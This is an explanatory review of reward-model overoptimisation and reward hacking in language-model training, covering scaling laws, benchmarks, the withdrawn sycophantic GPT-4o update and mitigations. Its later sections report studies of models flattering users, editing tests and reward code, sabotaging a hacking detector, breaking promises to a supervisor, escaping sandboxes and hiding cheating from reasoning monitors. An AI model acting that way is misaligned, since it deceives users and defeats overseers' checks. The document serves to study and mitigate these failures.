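Their *gold* model was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. It compared pairs of the policy's answers and always chose the one it scored higher. The researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of these comparisons and kept another 10,000 for testing. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and used the gold score as the measure of true quality.

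They expressed how far the policy had moved as d = √KL, where KL is its divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n, KL is log n − (n − 1)/n. The gold score followed a different curve for each method:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score over the starting policy, in standard deviations. The coefficient α describes the early improvement, and β describes how strongly the curve bends downwards. Each method has its own values of α and β.

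With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n formula gives:

| Answers sampled (n) | KL | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The slope, α − 2βd, is zero at the peak, so d = α/(2β) = 2 and the gain is α²/(4β) = 1. Sampling more than 147 answers uses more computation and makes the result worse, although the proxy's score keeps rising. The gain would fall to zero at d = 4, which takes about 24 million samples. Halving β doubles both the distance to the peak and its height.

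Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 before running that experiment. The formula for reinforcement learning is less reliable for small d, because it implies an infinitely steep rise at d = 0.

As the proxies grew, β fell smoothly, while α for reinforcement learning hardly changed. So a larger reward model mainly delays the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size performed little better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons improved the proxies, but making four passes over the same data did not.

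The policy with 6 billion parameters did not exploit the proxy more than the one with 1.2 billion. It gained less because it started from a higher gold score, but the gold scores of both policies peaked at almost the same KL.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a safe KL for one method can't be used to set a limit for the other. Some changes to a policy, such as a new habit of phrasing, add to KL without affecting quality. When the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning peaked at a higher gold score.

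*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same kind of decline in methods such as DPO, which train no separate reward model. The formula that describes the decline in reinforcement learning also fitted these methods when GPT-4 judged quality, with about half the error of a quadratic curve.

The main weakness of the gold-model experiments is that they treat the gold model as correct by definition. They measure how far a proxy departs from its labeller but not how far the labeller departs from what people want. In one of OpenAI's early experiments, for example, people watching video rewarded a robot hand that only appeared to grasp a ball. A proxy could match those judgements perfectly and still reward the wrong behaviour. The gold model and its proxies were all versions of GPT-3, so they may also have shared mistakes that the gold score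 could not reveal.

### Why true quality falls

Gao and colleagues use a classification of *Goodhart's law*, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. In its mildest form, the score is true quality plus random noise. Selecting for a high score then also selects for lucky noise. If both vary normally around zero,

expected quality = score × Var(quality) / [ Var(quality) + Var(noise) ]

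If quality and noise have equal variances, an answer that scores 2 has an expected quality of 1. The proxy score overstates the gain, but a higher score still means higher expected quality, so this kind of noise cannot explain a fall in quality.

The fall requires a pattern that holds in the training data but breaks outside it. Suppose the labellers compared answers of up to a few hundred words, and the longer ones were always better. The reward model may learn to score longer answers higher without limit, and a policy trained on it will write answers far longer than anyone wants. Gao and colleagues had seen such answers in other experiments, and they attribute most of β to failures of this kind.

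They also describe a case their experiments did not cover, in which a policy actively manipulates its reward model. They thought the models of 2022 were too weak to do this and warned that their curves might not hold for stronger ones.

### When a proxy counts as hackable

These experiments describe how quality falls for particular reward models. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked whether any proxy could rule out a fall. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ such that

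J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

where J is a policy's expected return. If no such pair exists, the proxy is *unhackable*, and no improvement in proxy return can lower the true return.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the robot's reward counts only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, which the owner would prefer. If the reward counts the attic and the bedroom, this reversal doesn't occur, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't.

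But a policy may also be random. A robot that cleans only the attic half the time, and otherwise cleans nothing, has an expected return of 0.5 under both rewards. One that always cleans only the kitchen gets 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward, so the proxy ranks the two policies in the wrong order.

Skalse and colleagues proved that, in every environment, if the set of policies includes all the random ones, an unhackable proxy must either rank every policy exactly as the true reward does or treat all policies as equally good. The theorem excludes true rewards that are themselves indifferent between all policies. A simple version of the argument uses a policy that tosses a weighted coin at the start to choose between the best and the worst behaviour. Suppose some other policy is as good as a 70% chance of the best behaviour according to the true reward, but only as good as a 40%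 chance according to the proxy. Then the true reward ranks it above a coin toss with a 55% chance of the best behaviour, while the proxy ranks it below. To avoid every such reversal, the two rewards must agree on the percentage for every policy.

A language model can represent any such mixture, because it assigns a probability to every text. The theorem also applies to nearly optimal policies, so considering only those does not help either.

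For a finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies can exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the original statement of this result by adding a condition on how often each policy takes each action in each state. If the policies' counts all lie on one straight line, any reward ranks the policies in the same order, in the reverse order or as equals, so no useful simplification exists. The paper also proves a similar impossibility result for learned world models, but finds no guarantee for finite lists in that setting.

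Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is very strict. A proxy counts as hackable even if the only policies it misranks are ones that training would never find. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward may undervalue a policy that solves climate change, but the robot is unlikely to find that policy. They still conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, and they recommend testing a policy trained on such a reward before using it.

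Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a looser definition of reward hacking in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy that earns less true reward than the base policy.

The table of invented gains shows how much the choice of definition matters. The best of 60,000 answers has a higher proxy score than the best of 147 but lower true quality, so the proxy is hackable in the strict sense. Choosing among 60,000 is not yet hacking in Laidlaw's sense, because the result is still 0.66 better than the starting policy. Hacking in that sense would begin only beyond 24 million answers, long after true quality had started to fall.

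### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

A reward model can also fail by giving the policy too little to learn from. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed that this can happen even if the reward model ranks every pair of answers correctly. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while training also depends on the gaps between them.

Suppose a policy writes good and mediocre essays equally often and almost never writes gibberish. One reward model scores a good essay 0.51, a mediocre one 0.49 and gibberish −1. It ranks all three correctly, but each essay's score is only 0.01 from the average, so training barely changes the policy. Another reward model scores them 1, −1 and 0. It wrongly ranks gibberish above the mediocre essay, but it pushes the policy towards good essays a hundred times as strongly.

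Razin and colleagues measure the gaps by *reward variance*, the variance of the scores over the policy's own answers. They prove that the time needed to raise the reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to 1 / (variance)^(1/3), so a thousandfold drop in variance makes this minimum time ten times as long. Since variance also depends on the policy, the best reward model for one language model can be a poor choice for another.

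To test this, they trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using an existing reward model as the true reward. Five proxies learned from different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from a public dataset. The researchers made a sixth by squeezing the true scores together without changing their order. The table shows three of the proxies, the squeezed model and the true reward, with all scores on a common scale:

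| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the public dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on 75% policy answers | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Trained only on the public dataset | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True scores squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

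The squeezed model improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate proxies did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one proxy raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. After one pass, the correlation with the gain in true reward was 0.83 for variance and −0.51 for accuracy on the public dataset. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

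These correlations come from a few reward models, one of which the researchers built to separate accuracy from variance, so the negative figure does not mean accuracy generally hurts. Inaccurate proxies also stopped helping sooner in long runs, and sometimes began to do harm. In another experiment, training with the highest-variance reward model raised the proxy score the most, but the model was too inaccurate for true quality to improve as much. Accuracy alone is enough for best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores.

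### What benchmark scores predict

Most developers choose a reward model by its accuracy on a public benchmark. Lambert and colleagues introduced the first widely used one, RewardBench, in 2024. It tests whether a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score. Later that year, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* reported that, among the top models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after reinforcement learning.

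*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test. A reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. The 1,865 prompts cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and a new category called Ties. About 70% of the prompts are questions from real users that no earlier benchmark had published, which reduces the chance that developers have tuned their models to them.

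Ties contains questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a colour of the rainbow." A reward model should score every correct colour above every wrong answer, and the gap between right and wrong answers should exceed the gaps among the right ones. Otherwise, training might push a policy towards always answering "red".

On RewardBench 2, leading reward models scored at least 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. The best model averaged 84.1% but scored 66.3% on prompts with precise instructions, such as to avoid the letter u.

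Malik and colleagues then checked whether the benchmark scores predict anything useful. They do for best-of-16 sampling, where the correlation between benchmark score and the quality of the chosen answers was 0.87 across 113 reward models.

For reinforcement learning, they trained a policy with each of 17 reward models. Reward models with very low benchmark scores produced poor policies, but those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 produced about equally good ones. Some top-scoring reward models barely improved the policy. These had started from a different language model than the policy, or had been trained on a different kind of prompt than the policy was.

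The difference between the two uses makes sense because best-of-16 can make no answer more than 16 times as likely, so the reward model mostly scores familiar text. Reinforcement learning moves the policy further from its starting point, and its speed depends on how well the reward model separates that policy's answers. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own language model instead of using the finished reward model.

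*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a later benchmark, tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences. The paper compares the benchmark's ranking of reward models with their ranking by results when used for best-of-n and reinforcement learning. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the agreement was 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for reinforcement learning, compared with 0.03 to 0.14 for two rival benchmarks. The new benchmark is better, but it still gives a developer little help in choosing between two reward models.

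### Long answers and agreeable ones

Length is the best-known feature that reward models overrate. The summarisation models of 2020 already had this bias. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Prasann Singhal and colleagues found that rewarding length alone reproduced most of the improvement they had obtained from reinforcement learning with a learned reward.

Length can mislead even if long answers in the data are better. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model can use length as a sign of information. A policy trained on that reward can then add words without adding information.

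Penalising length, the obvious correction, did not prevent over-optimisation in the 2024 work on direct methods. It changed how quality varied with KL and may have made over-optimisation worse. Smaller models relied more heavily on length, as did models held closer to their starting point. Length seems to be an easy feature to exploit early on, and removing it leaves other features to exploit.

*Sycophancy*, the tendency of an assistant to tell users what they want to hear, is harder to correct because no program can count agreement with the user. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written answer supporting a user's mistaken belief over a correct answer. Held-out comparisons do not reveal this mistake or others that the judges share.

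### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on the evening of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward, which had kept sycophancy in check.

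Adding users' ratings to a primary reward can teach a policy to flatter, even when the ratings carry less weight than the primary reward. Suppose the primary reward gives an honest reply 1 and a flattering one 0.6, while the users' ratings give them 0.2 and 1. If the ratings count for 0.3 as much as the primary reward, the honest reply has the higher total, 1.06 to 0.90. At a weight of 0.6, the flattering reply has the higher total, 1.20 to 1.12, so the policy learns to flatter even though neither reward has changed.

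Before the update's release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small share of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users.

The trial could hardly have caught the problem, because the company measured its success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that had helped train the policy. Ziegler's group had the same difficulty when its own labellers evaluated summaries that copied the article.

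This account comes from OpenAI, which calls its explanation an early assessment. The account does not give the weights of the rewards or show what happens if only the ratings are removed, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI also says that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics are good. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, noted that one default personality cannot suit all 500 million people who then used ChatGPT each week.

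### Several reward models instead of one

When one reward model overrates an answer by accident, another may not. Thomas Coste and colleagues used this idea in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, which repeated the gold-model experiment with several proxies. One of their rules takes the lowest score in the group. If five models score an answer 3, 3, 3, 3 and −1, the average is 2.2, but this rule gives it −1. Such cautious rules practically eliminated the decline in gold score for best-of-n, but for reinforcement learning they also needed a small KL penalty.

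Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable result in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). Ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not end it, because all the members sometimes made the same mistake. If long answers won most of the comparisons, every model trained on them may overrate length, and then even the lowest of five scores will be too high. Ensembles of separately pretrained models did better than those whose members differed only in their final training on comparisons, but developers rarely want to pay to pretrain several language models. Razin and colleagues suggest that an ensemble might also speed up training, because it is less likely to give all of a policy's answers nearly the same score.

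### Fresh labels

Collecting new comparisons of the current policy's answers addresses distribution shift directly. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If a policy covers the distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the predicted gain is

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

With α = 1, β = 0.5 and d = 2.72, the predicted gain is 1.36 with one round and 3.24 with four. This estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, but the researchers tested neither assumption. It must also fail for large k, because the predicted gain grows without limit.

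The experiments by Razin and colleagues offer more direct evidence. Replacing the public dataset with the policy's own answers raised accuracy on those answers from 58.7% to 66.0% and doubled the reward variance. But it lowered accuracy on the public dataset from 76.2% to 63.0%. A mixture with 75% policy answers kept nearly all the benefit and lost only three points on the public dataset.

A developer may also use new feedback to correct an existing proxy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, the best policy for the repaired reward is at least as good as a reference policy. This rules out hacking in Laidlaw's sense, but optimisation could still find a better policy and then move to a worse one.

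Fresh labels can't correct mistakes that the labellers keep making. ChatGPT's users supplied many fresh judgements of the current model, and these probably made it more sycophantic.

### Keeping the policy close

Developers can also stop training before the policy moves too far from its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had much the same effect as early stopping. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score, though they warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Fluri and colleagues proved that a reward model with low test error can still lead to high regret, even when training includes a KL penalty.

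One reason is that KL grows slowly as the policy's texts become rarer under the reference model. In the earlier example of two replies, the reference model wrote a strange reply 1% of the time, and a policy that always wrote it had a KL of 4.6. If the reference model wrote it only 0.01% of the time, the KL would only double, to 9.2. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend *chi-squared divergence* instead, which is the average of π(y | x) / ρ(y | x) over the policy's own texts, minus 1. It is 99 in the first case and 9,999 in the second.

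Chi-squared divergence has a direct connection to test error:

average error under the new policy ≤ √[ (1 + χ²) × mean squared error under the reference model ]

If the typical error on the reference model's texts is 0.1, a policy with χ² = 3 can have an average error of at most 0.2. With χ² = 99, the limit is 1.0. But a similar inequality limits how much the policy can improve, so a tight constraint trades some of the benefit of training for safety.

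How far to let the policy move should depend on how much the reward model has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the gain in true reward from M comparisons and a KL of at most K:

gain ≤ σ √( 2 × min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

Here σ is the standard deviation of true quality among possible answers, and p is the share of them relevant to a given prompt. The limit holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers. Even someone who learned the exact quality of all of them could do no better than choose the best one, and the best of n draws from a bell curve lies roughly √(2 log n) standard deviations above the average.

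The formula implies that K should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons justify raising K by only about 2.3. Raising K further brings no gain and risks over-optimisation.

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted effect of data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies. They increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached at each size. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for a curve in √M. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, and did slightly better than √(log M) when the labels were noisy. The benefit of adding comparisons therefore clearly shrinks fast, but the exact rate remains uncertain.

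The theory treats the quality of each answer as independent of the others, but a neural network can use one comparison to learn about similar answers that nobody has compared. The researchers also used no human labels and trained no policy by reinforcement learning. Developers can use the slow growth of K as a guide, but they still have to find the safe distance for their own reward model by checking the policy's answers as the policy moves.

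## Models that satisfy the grader instead of the task

Gao and colleagues thought the language models of 2022 were too weak to manipulate their reward models. Newer models can reason about their *grader*, the program, reward model or other language model that assigns the reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a late training version of OpenAI's o3. The user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should output an even number and answered 4.

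### When the observed reward is false

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, separated the true reward of a state from the reward that the agent observes there:

observed reward in s = C( s, true reward in s )

C is the *corruption function*, which leaves the reward unchanged in most states. But standing in the shower might short-circuit a cleaning robot's reward sensor so that it always reads 1. This error is the same on every visit, so it doesn't average out as ordinary noise would, and a robot that maximises observed reward stays in the shower.

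If there are no limits on how rewards can be corrupted, no agent can protect itself against corruption. The proof pairs each world with a mirror world. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the mirror world replaces every true reward r with 1 − r, while its corruption function undoes the change. The agent observes the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. If its average true reward is 0.9 per step in one world, it is 0.1 in the other.

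Knowing that only a few states are corrupt doesn't help much either, because in ordinary reinforcement learning the robot observes a state's reward only while in that state. Suppose it observes 0 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower, and knows at most one of these readings is false. The true rewards could still be 0 and 1, both 0, or both 1. But suppose it can also learn about each room while standing in the other, for instance by asking someone in the kitchen what showering is worth. If it learns in both rooms that the kitchen is worth 0 and the shower 1, those values must be right, since any other pair of rewards would mean that both rooms were corrupt.

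Everitt and colleagues call this *decoupled* feedback. They prove that an agent can learn the true reward if, for every state, it gets reports of its reward from a place known to be safe or from more than 2q places, where q is the largest possible number of corrupt ones. In the second case, a majority vote gives the right answer. Careful human evaluations made in the laboratory could meet the first condition. However, the proof covers only errors that depend on where the agent is when it receives the report, and a person who misjudges a piece of work will misjudge it in the laboratory too.

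When no better feedback is available, an agent can optimise less hard. A *quantilising* agent picks at random among the states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold, instead of seeking the state with the highest observed reward. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, and good states are common and easy to stay in, it loses at most about 0.06 per step out of a possible reward of 1. An ordinary agent can lose nearly all of its possible reward under the same conditions. The guarantee weakens where false rewards are common, and the researchers describe their more general version as unsuitable for practical use.

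### Gaming, influencing and tampering

The 2017 paper treats a buggy evaluation program, a deceived supervisor and a hijacked reward signal as one problem. Tom Everitt, Marcus Hutter and colleagues later separated them in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). The difference is easy to see with an agent that has to repair a program:

- *Exploiting a flawed reward.* The tests try only three inputs, so the agent writes the three expected outputs into the program. The grader works exactly as its designers built it, as the score did in CoastRunners.
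- *Influencing the feedback.* The agent writes a confident report that hides the remaining bug, and the user rates the repair highly. If a reward model learns from such ratings, it will score similar reports highly in future.
- *Altering the reward process.* The agent edits the test file so that every test passes.

Everitt and Hutter's group proposed an agent that judges every plan by its current reward function. Such an agent gains nothing by rewriting that function to always return 1, because the current function still gives a broken program 0. But this only works for agents that plan with an explicit reward function. The usual training of a language model makes whatever scored well more likely, so if the model edits the tests even once and gets the reward, training reinforces the edit.

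Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic looked for this behaviour in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). They trained a model on a series of tasks that it could cheat at, beginning with flattery, then gave it access to a copy of the code that computed its reward. The model rewrote the code in 45 of 32,768 trials, although it had not been trained to. A model without the earlier training never did so in 100,000 trials. The rate was very low even with that training. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) lists the result among findings obtained "under constructed conditions".

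### Cheating in production environments

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used a setup closer to ordinary practice in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They taught a pretrained model about some reward hacks through extra documents or hints in the prompt, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training that they knew were exploitable. One hack ended the program before any test could fail. The model learned to use the hacks, and the researchers then tested its other behaviour.

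At about the time the model learned to cheat, its behavior also worsened in tests unrelated to passing code checks. When the researchers asked it to help write a detector for reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. In half of its answers to a simple question about its goals, its reasoning included a plan to hide harmful aims behind a friendly reply. Researchers call this spread from one kind of misconduct to others *emergent misalignment*. Owain Evans and colleagues had found it earlier in 2025, when a model they trained to write insecure code began to give dangerous advice on unrelated subjects.

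Anthropic's model had seen descriptions of the hacks before training, so the experiment does not show how often a model would discover them on its own. The researchers also chose environments with known loopholes. Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute ran a follow-up outside Anthropic's production environments. The title of their report, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, suggests a weaker result.

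### Measuring what a model does for its grader

A model can cheat out of habit, without any representation of the grader, or behave perfectly because it expects the grader to reward good behaviour. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI tried to detect the second case. They define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Their paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), explains that simpler measurements fail because a model can reason about a grader without writing that reasoning down, and may treat a prompt that states the grader's preferences as a trap.

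The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs by further training:

1. They generated thousands of articles, memos and other documents about a fictional world in which the grader rewards double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones.
2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents that reversed the two preferences.
3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and counted how often each used double quotation marks.

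The measure is the difference between the two copies:

gap = rate(grader wants double, users want single) − rate(grader wants single, users want double)

A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference. The opposing preference matters because a model told only that graders like double quotation marks may infer that users like them too, and use them to please users. For most results, the researchers compare odds instead of percentages, so a rise from 98% to 99% counts about as much as one from 50% to 67%.

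To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained models to please a known party: the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. The gaps usually identified the right party, but the model trained to please users slightly favored the grader in three of four sets of tasks.

They then tested four versions of o3 saved during a training run for capabilities, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew between the early and late versions, whether the grader was set against the user, the leadership or a fictional EU law. Gaps between pairs that didn't include the grader changed much less, so it is unlikely that the gap grew because later versions absorbed the documents better. But the growth was clear in only two of the four main sets of tasks, and results were mixed in the other two.

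A further experiment concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then could finish its coding task only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Documents: grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Documents: grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
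| Late | 87% | 9% |

Before it saw any documents, the late version already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate, so the documents about a ruthless grader did not teach it to lie. The documents about an honest grader mostly stopped it from lying. A test in which the model could falsify regulatory reports showed the same pattern.

The evidence is mixed on whether the model also reasoned about the grader more as training went on. On prompts designed to elicit such reasoning, the two versions wrote about the grader at nearly the same rate, in 30 to 32% of transcripts. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier work by two of them that did find an increase over the same training run. Anthropic monitored Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity and found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the model wrote nothing about grading. Awareness alone does not show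 that the model acted on it.

Training a model to cheat had a larger effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on coding tasks until they edited the test files. When the models chose between two ways of writing a loop, the average gap in favour of the grader was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for its cheating version. For the other model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned the hacks that the models had learned, so the cheating versions had learned something more general than those hacks.

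All the evidence on growth during training comes from one run of one family of models, mostly on short tasks. A measured gap of zero would also be hard to interpret, because the researchers had to revise their documents many times before models acted on them.

### Agents with impossible tasks

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity benchmark attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents mainly wanted clues about how the scorer worked, rather than the benchmark's answer keys. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks, and they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained an answer.

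The following month, Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of how such tasks affect a model. They trained a version of Claude on the worst environments they could find and named it "Hacker Opus". According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, the model readily cheated on benchmarks and also hacked in a simulation of the conditions OpenAI's agents had faced. The Brazilian magazine Exame (2026) reports that in simulated security tests it escaped from an isolated area and tried to obtain credentials.

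Hacker Opus behaved no worse than the regular model on tests that involved no hacking, benchmarks or grading. It refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape to the internet when someone urged it to. But it would do such things if the researchers told it that it would be graded and made a grader clearly visible. Anthropic built the experiment to provoke this behaviour, so the experiment can't be used to estimate how often ordinary models misbehave.

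### A goal, a habit or a bad task

These results may mean that training teaches models to pursue reward as a goal. If so, a model's conduct should change whenever its beliefs about the grader change, including on tasks unlike those it trained on. The experiments with o3 support this, since the same model was mostly honest or mostly dishonest depending on what it had learned about the grader. But they do not show the model's motive, because a model that valued the grader's approval for its own sake would produce the same measured gap as one that sought approval to avoid being retrained. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that some motivations similar to wanting high reward in the current episode are at least as plausible and carry different risks.

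A second reading is that the misconduct is a habit specific to graded settings, which predicts that models will cheat when a task looks like a test and behave normally elsewhere. The pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist, whose argument Astral Codex Ten summarises, used GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable for everyday work and saw overconfidence and invented facts but no elaborate deception. Yet when METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release, it detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. One user's experience is weak evidence, but Hacker Opus showed the same difference in behaviour under controlled conditions.

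The late o3 kept its promises when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, which a simple habit of cheating whenever a grader is present cannot explain. A more flexible habit of finding out what is graded and doing that would explain it, but such a habit differs from a goal only in where it applies. Højmark and colleagues describe reward-seeking as something a model may do in one kind of setting but not another. The habit and goal readings therefore differ mainly over unfamiliar settings, and Hacker Opus gives a reason for caution there. The behavior depended on whether a request looked graded, and a company that checks its agents' work with automatic tests may make ordinary work look graded.

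The third reading blames the tasks. Exame, for example, attributes reward hacking to a badly specified task or a loophole in the evaluation, without any human-like intention to cheat. On this reading, misconduct should disappear once the tasks are sound. This explains well how cheating begins, since no honest solution to an impossible task can earn reward. But it can't explain why Redwood's cheating models still followed the grader's preference in loops on tasks that had no loophole and that they could solve honestly.

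None of these readings explains why misconduct spread so widely in Anthropic's 2025 study and so little in its 2026 study. Astral Codex Ten guesses that Hacker Opus may have treated cheating as an acceptable part of training. The guess is based on Evans's work, in which a model that wrote insecure code for a class on security did not become worse in general. Comparing the two Anthropic studies can't test this guess because they used different models and environments, but one of the fixes MacDiarmid's group tried does test it.

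### Repairs to tasks, graders and instructions

MacDiarmid and colleagues told the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable, a method called *inoculation prompting*. The model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but its misconduct on other tests fell by 75 to 90%. The effect of the cheating therefore depended on how the instructions described it. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) uses a range of such instructions. One asks the model to hack "because this will help us understand our environments better", while another says that only dangerously misaligned AIs would hack.

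A model trained with inoculation still games its tests. Højmark and colleagues call inoculation a partial remedy and cite Jan Dubiński and others (2026), who found that common interventions can hide misalignment until some cue in the context triggers it.

Changing what a model has read about hacking has been less successful than changing its instructions. In preliminary work at Anthropic, Hu, Wright and colleagues found that documents discussing a model's tendency to hack could raise or lower the amount of hacking, even though they contained no examples of it. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tried to inoculate a model against the wider misalignment by training it on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The documents did not prevent the misalignment when the model was then trained on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests.

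A developer can also keep the model from learning the hacks, which prevented the misalignment in MacDiarmid's study. Safety training on ordinary chat prompts improved the model's behavior in chat but left much of its misbehavior on agentic tasks. More varied safety training worked better.

Better graders can greatly change what a model learns. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models to answer questions about charts. When the reward depended only on the answer's format, it rose to 4.7 times its starting level, while accuracy rose to only 1.1 times. Each unit of added reward brought 0.17 units of accuracy, compared with 0.72 to 0.77 when the reward also depended on the answer's content. Even with these better rewards, the gains in reward were often concentrated on answers that a stricter check rejected.

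When developers can't find every loophole in advance, a second model can monitor training for cheating and either penalise suspicious attempts or drop them from the data. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) sets the sensible standard that cheating should fall while honest performance still improves, which rules out a monitor that only stops the model from learning.

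If a monitor's output affects the reward, the monitor becomes part of the grader, and the model can learn to satisfy it too. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found that a monitor could catch many hacks by reading a model's reasoning, because the model often wrote that it meant to cheat. When they penalised such reasoning heavily during training, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it, and the monitor caught far less of the cheating.
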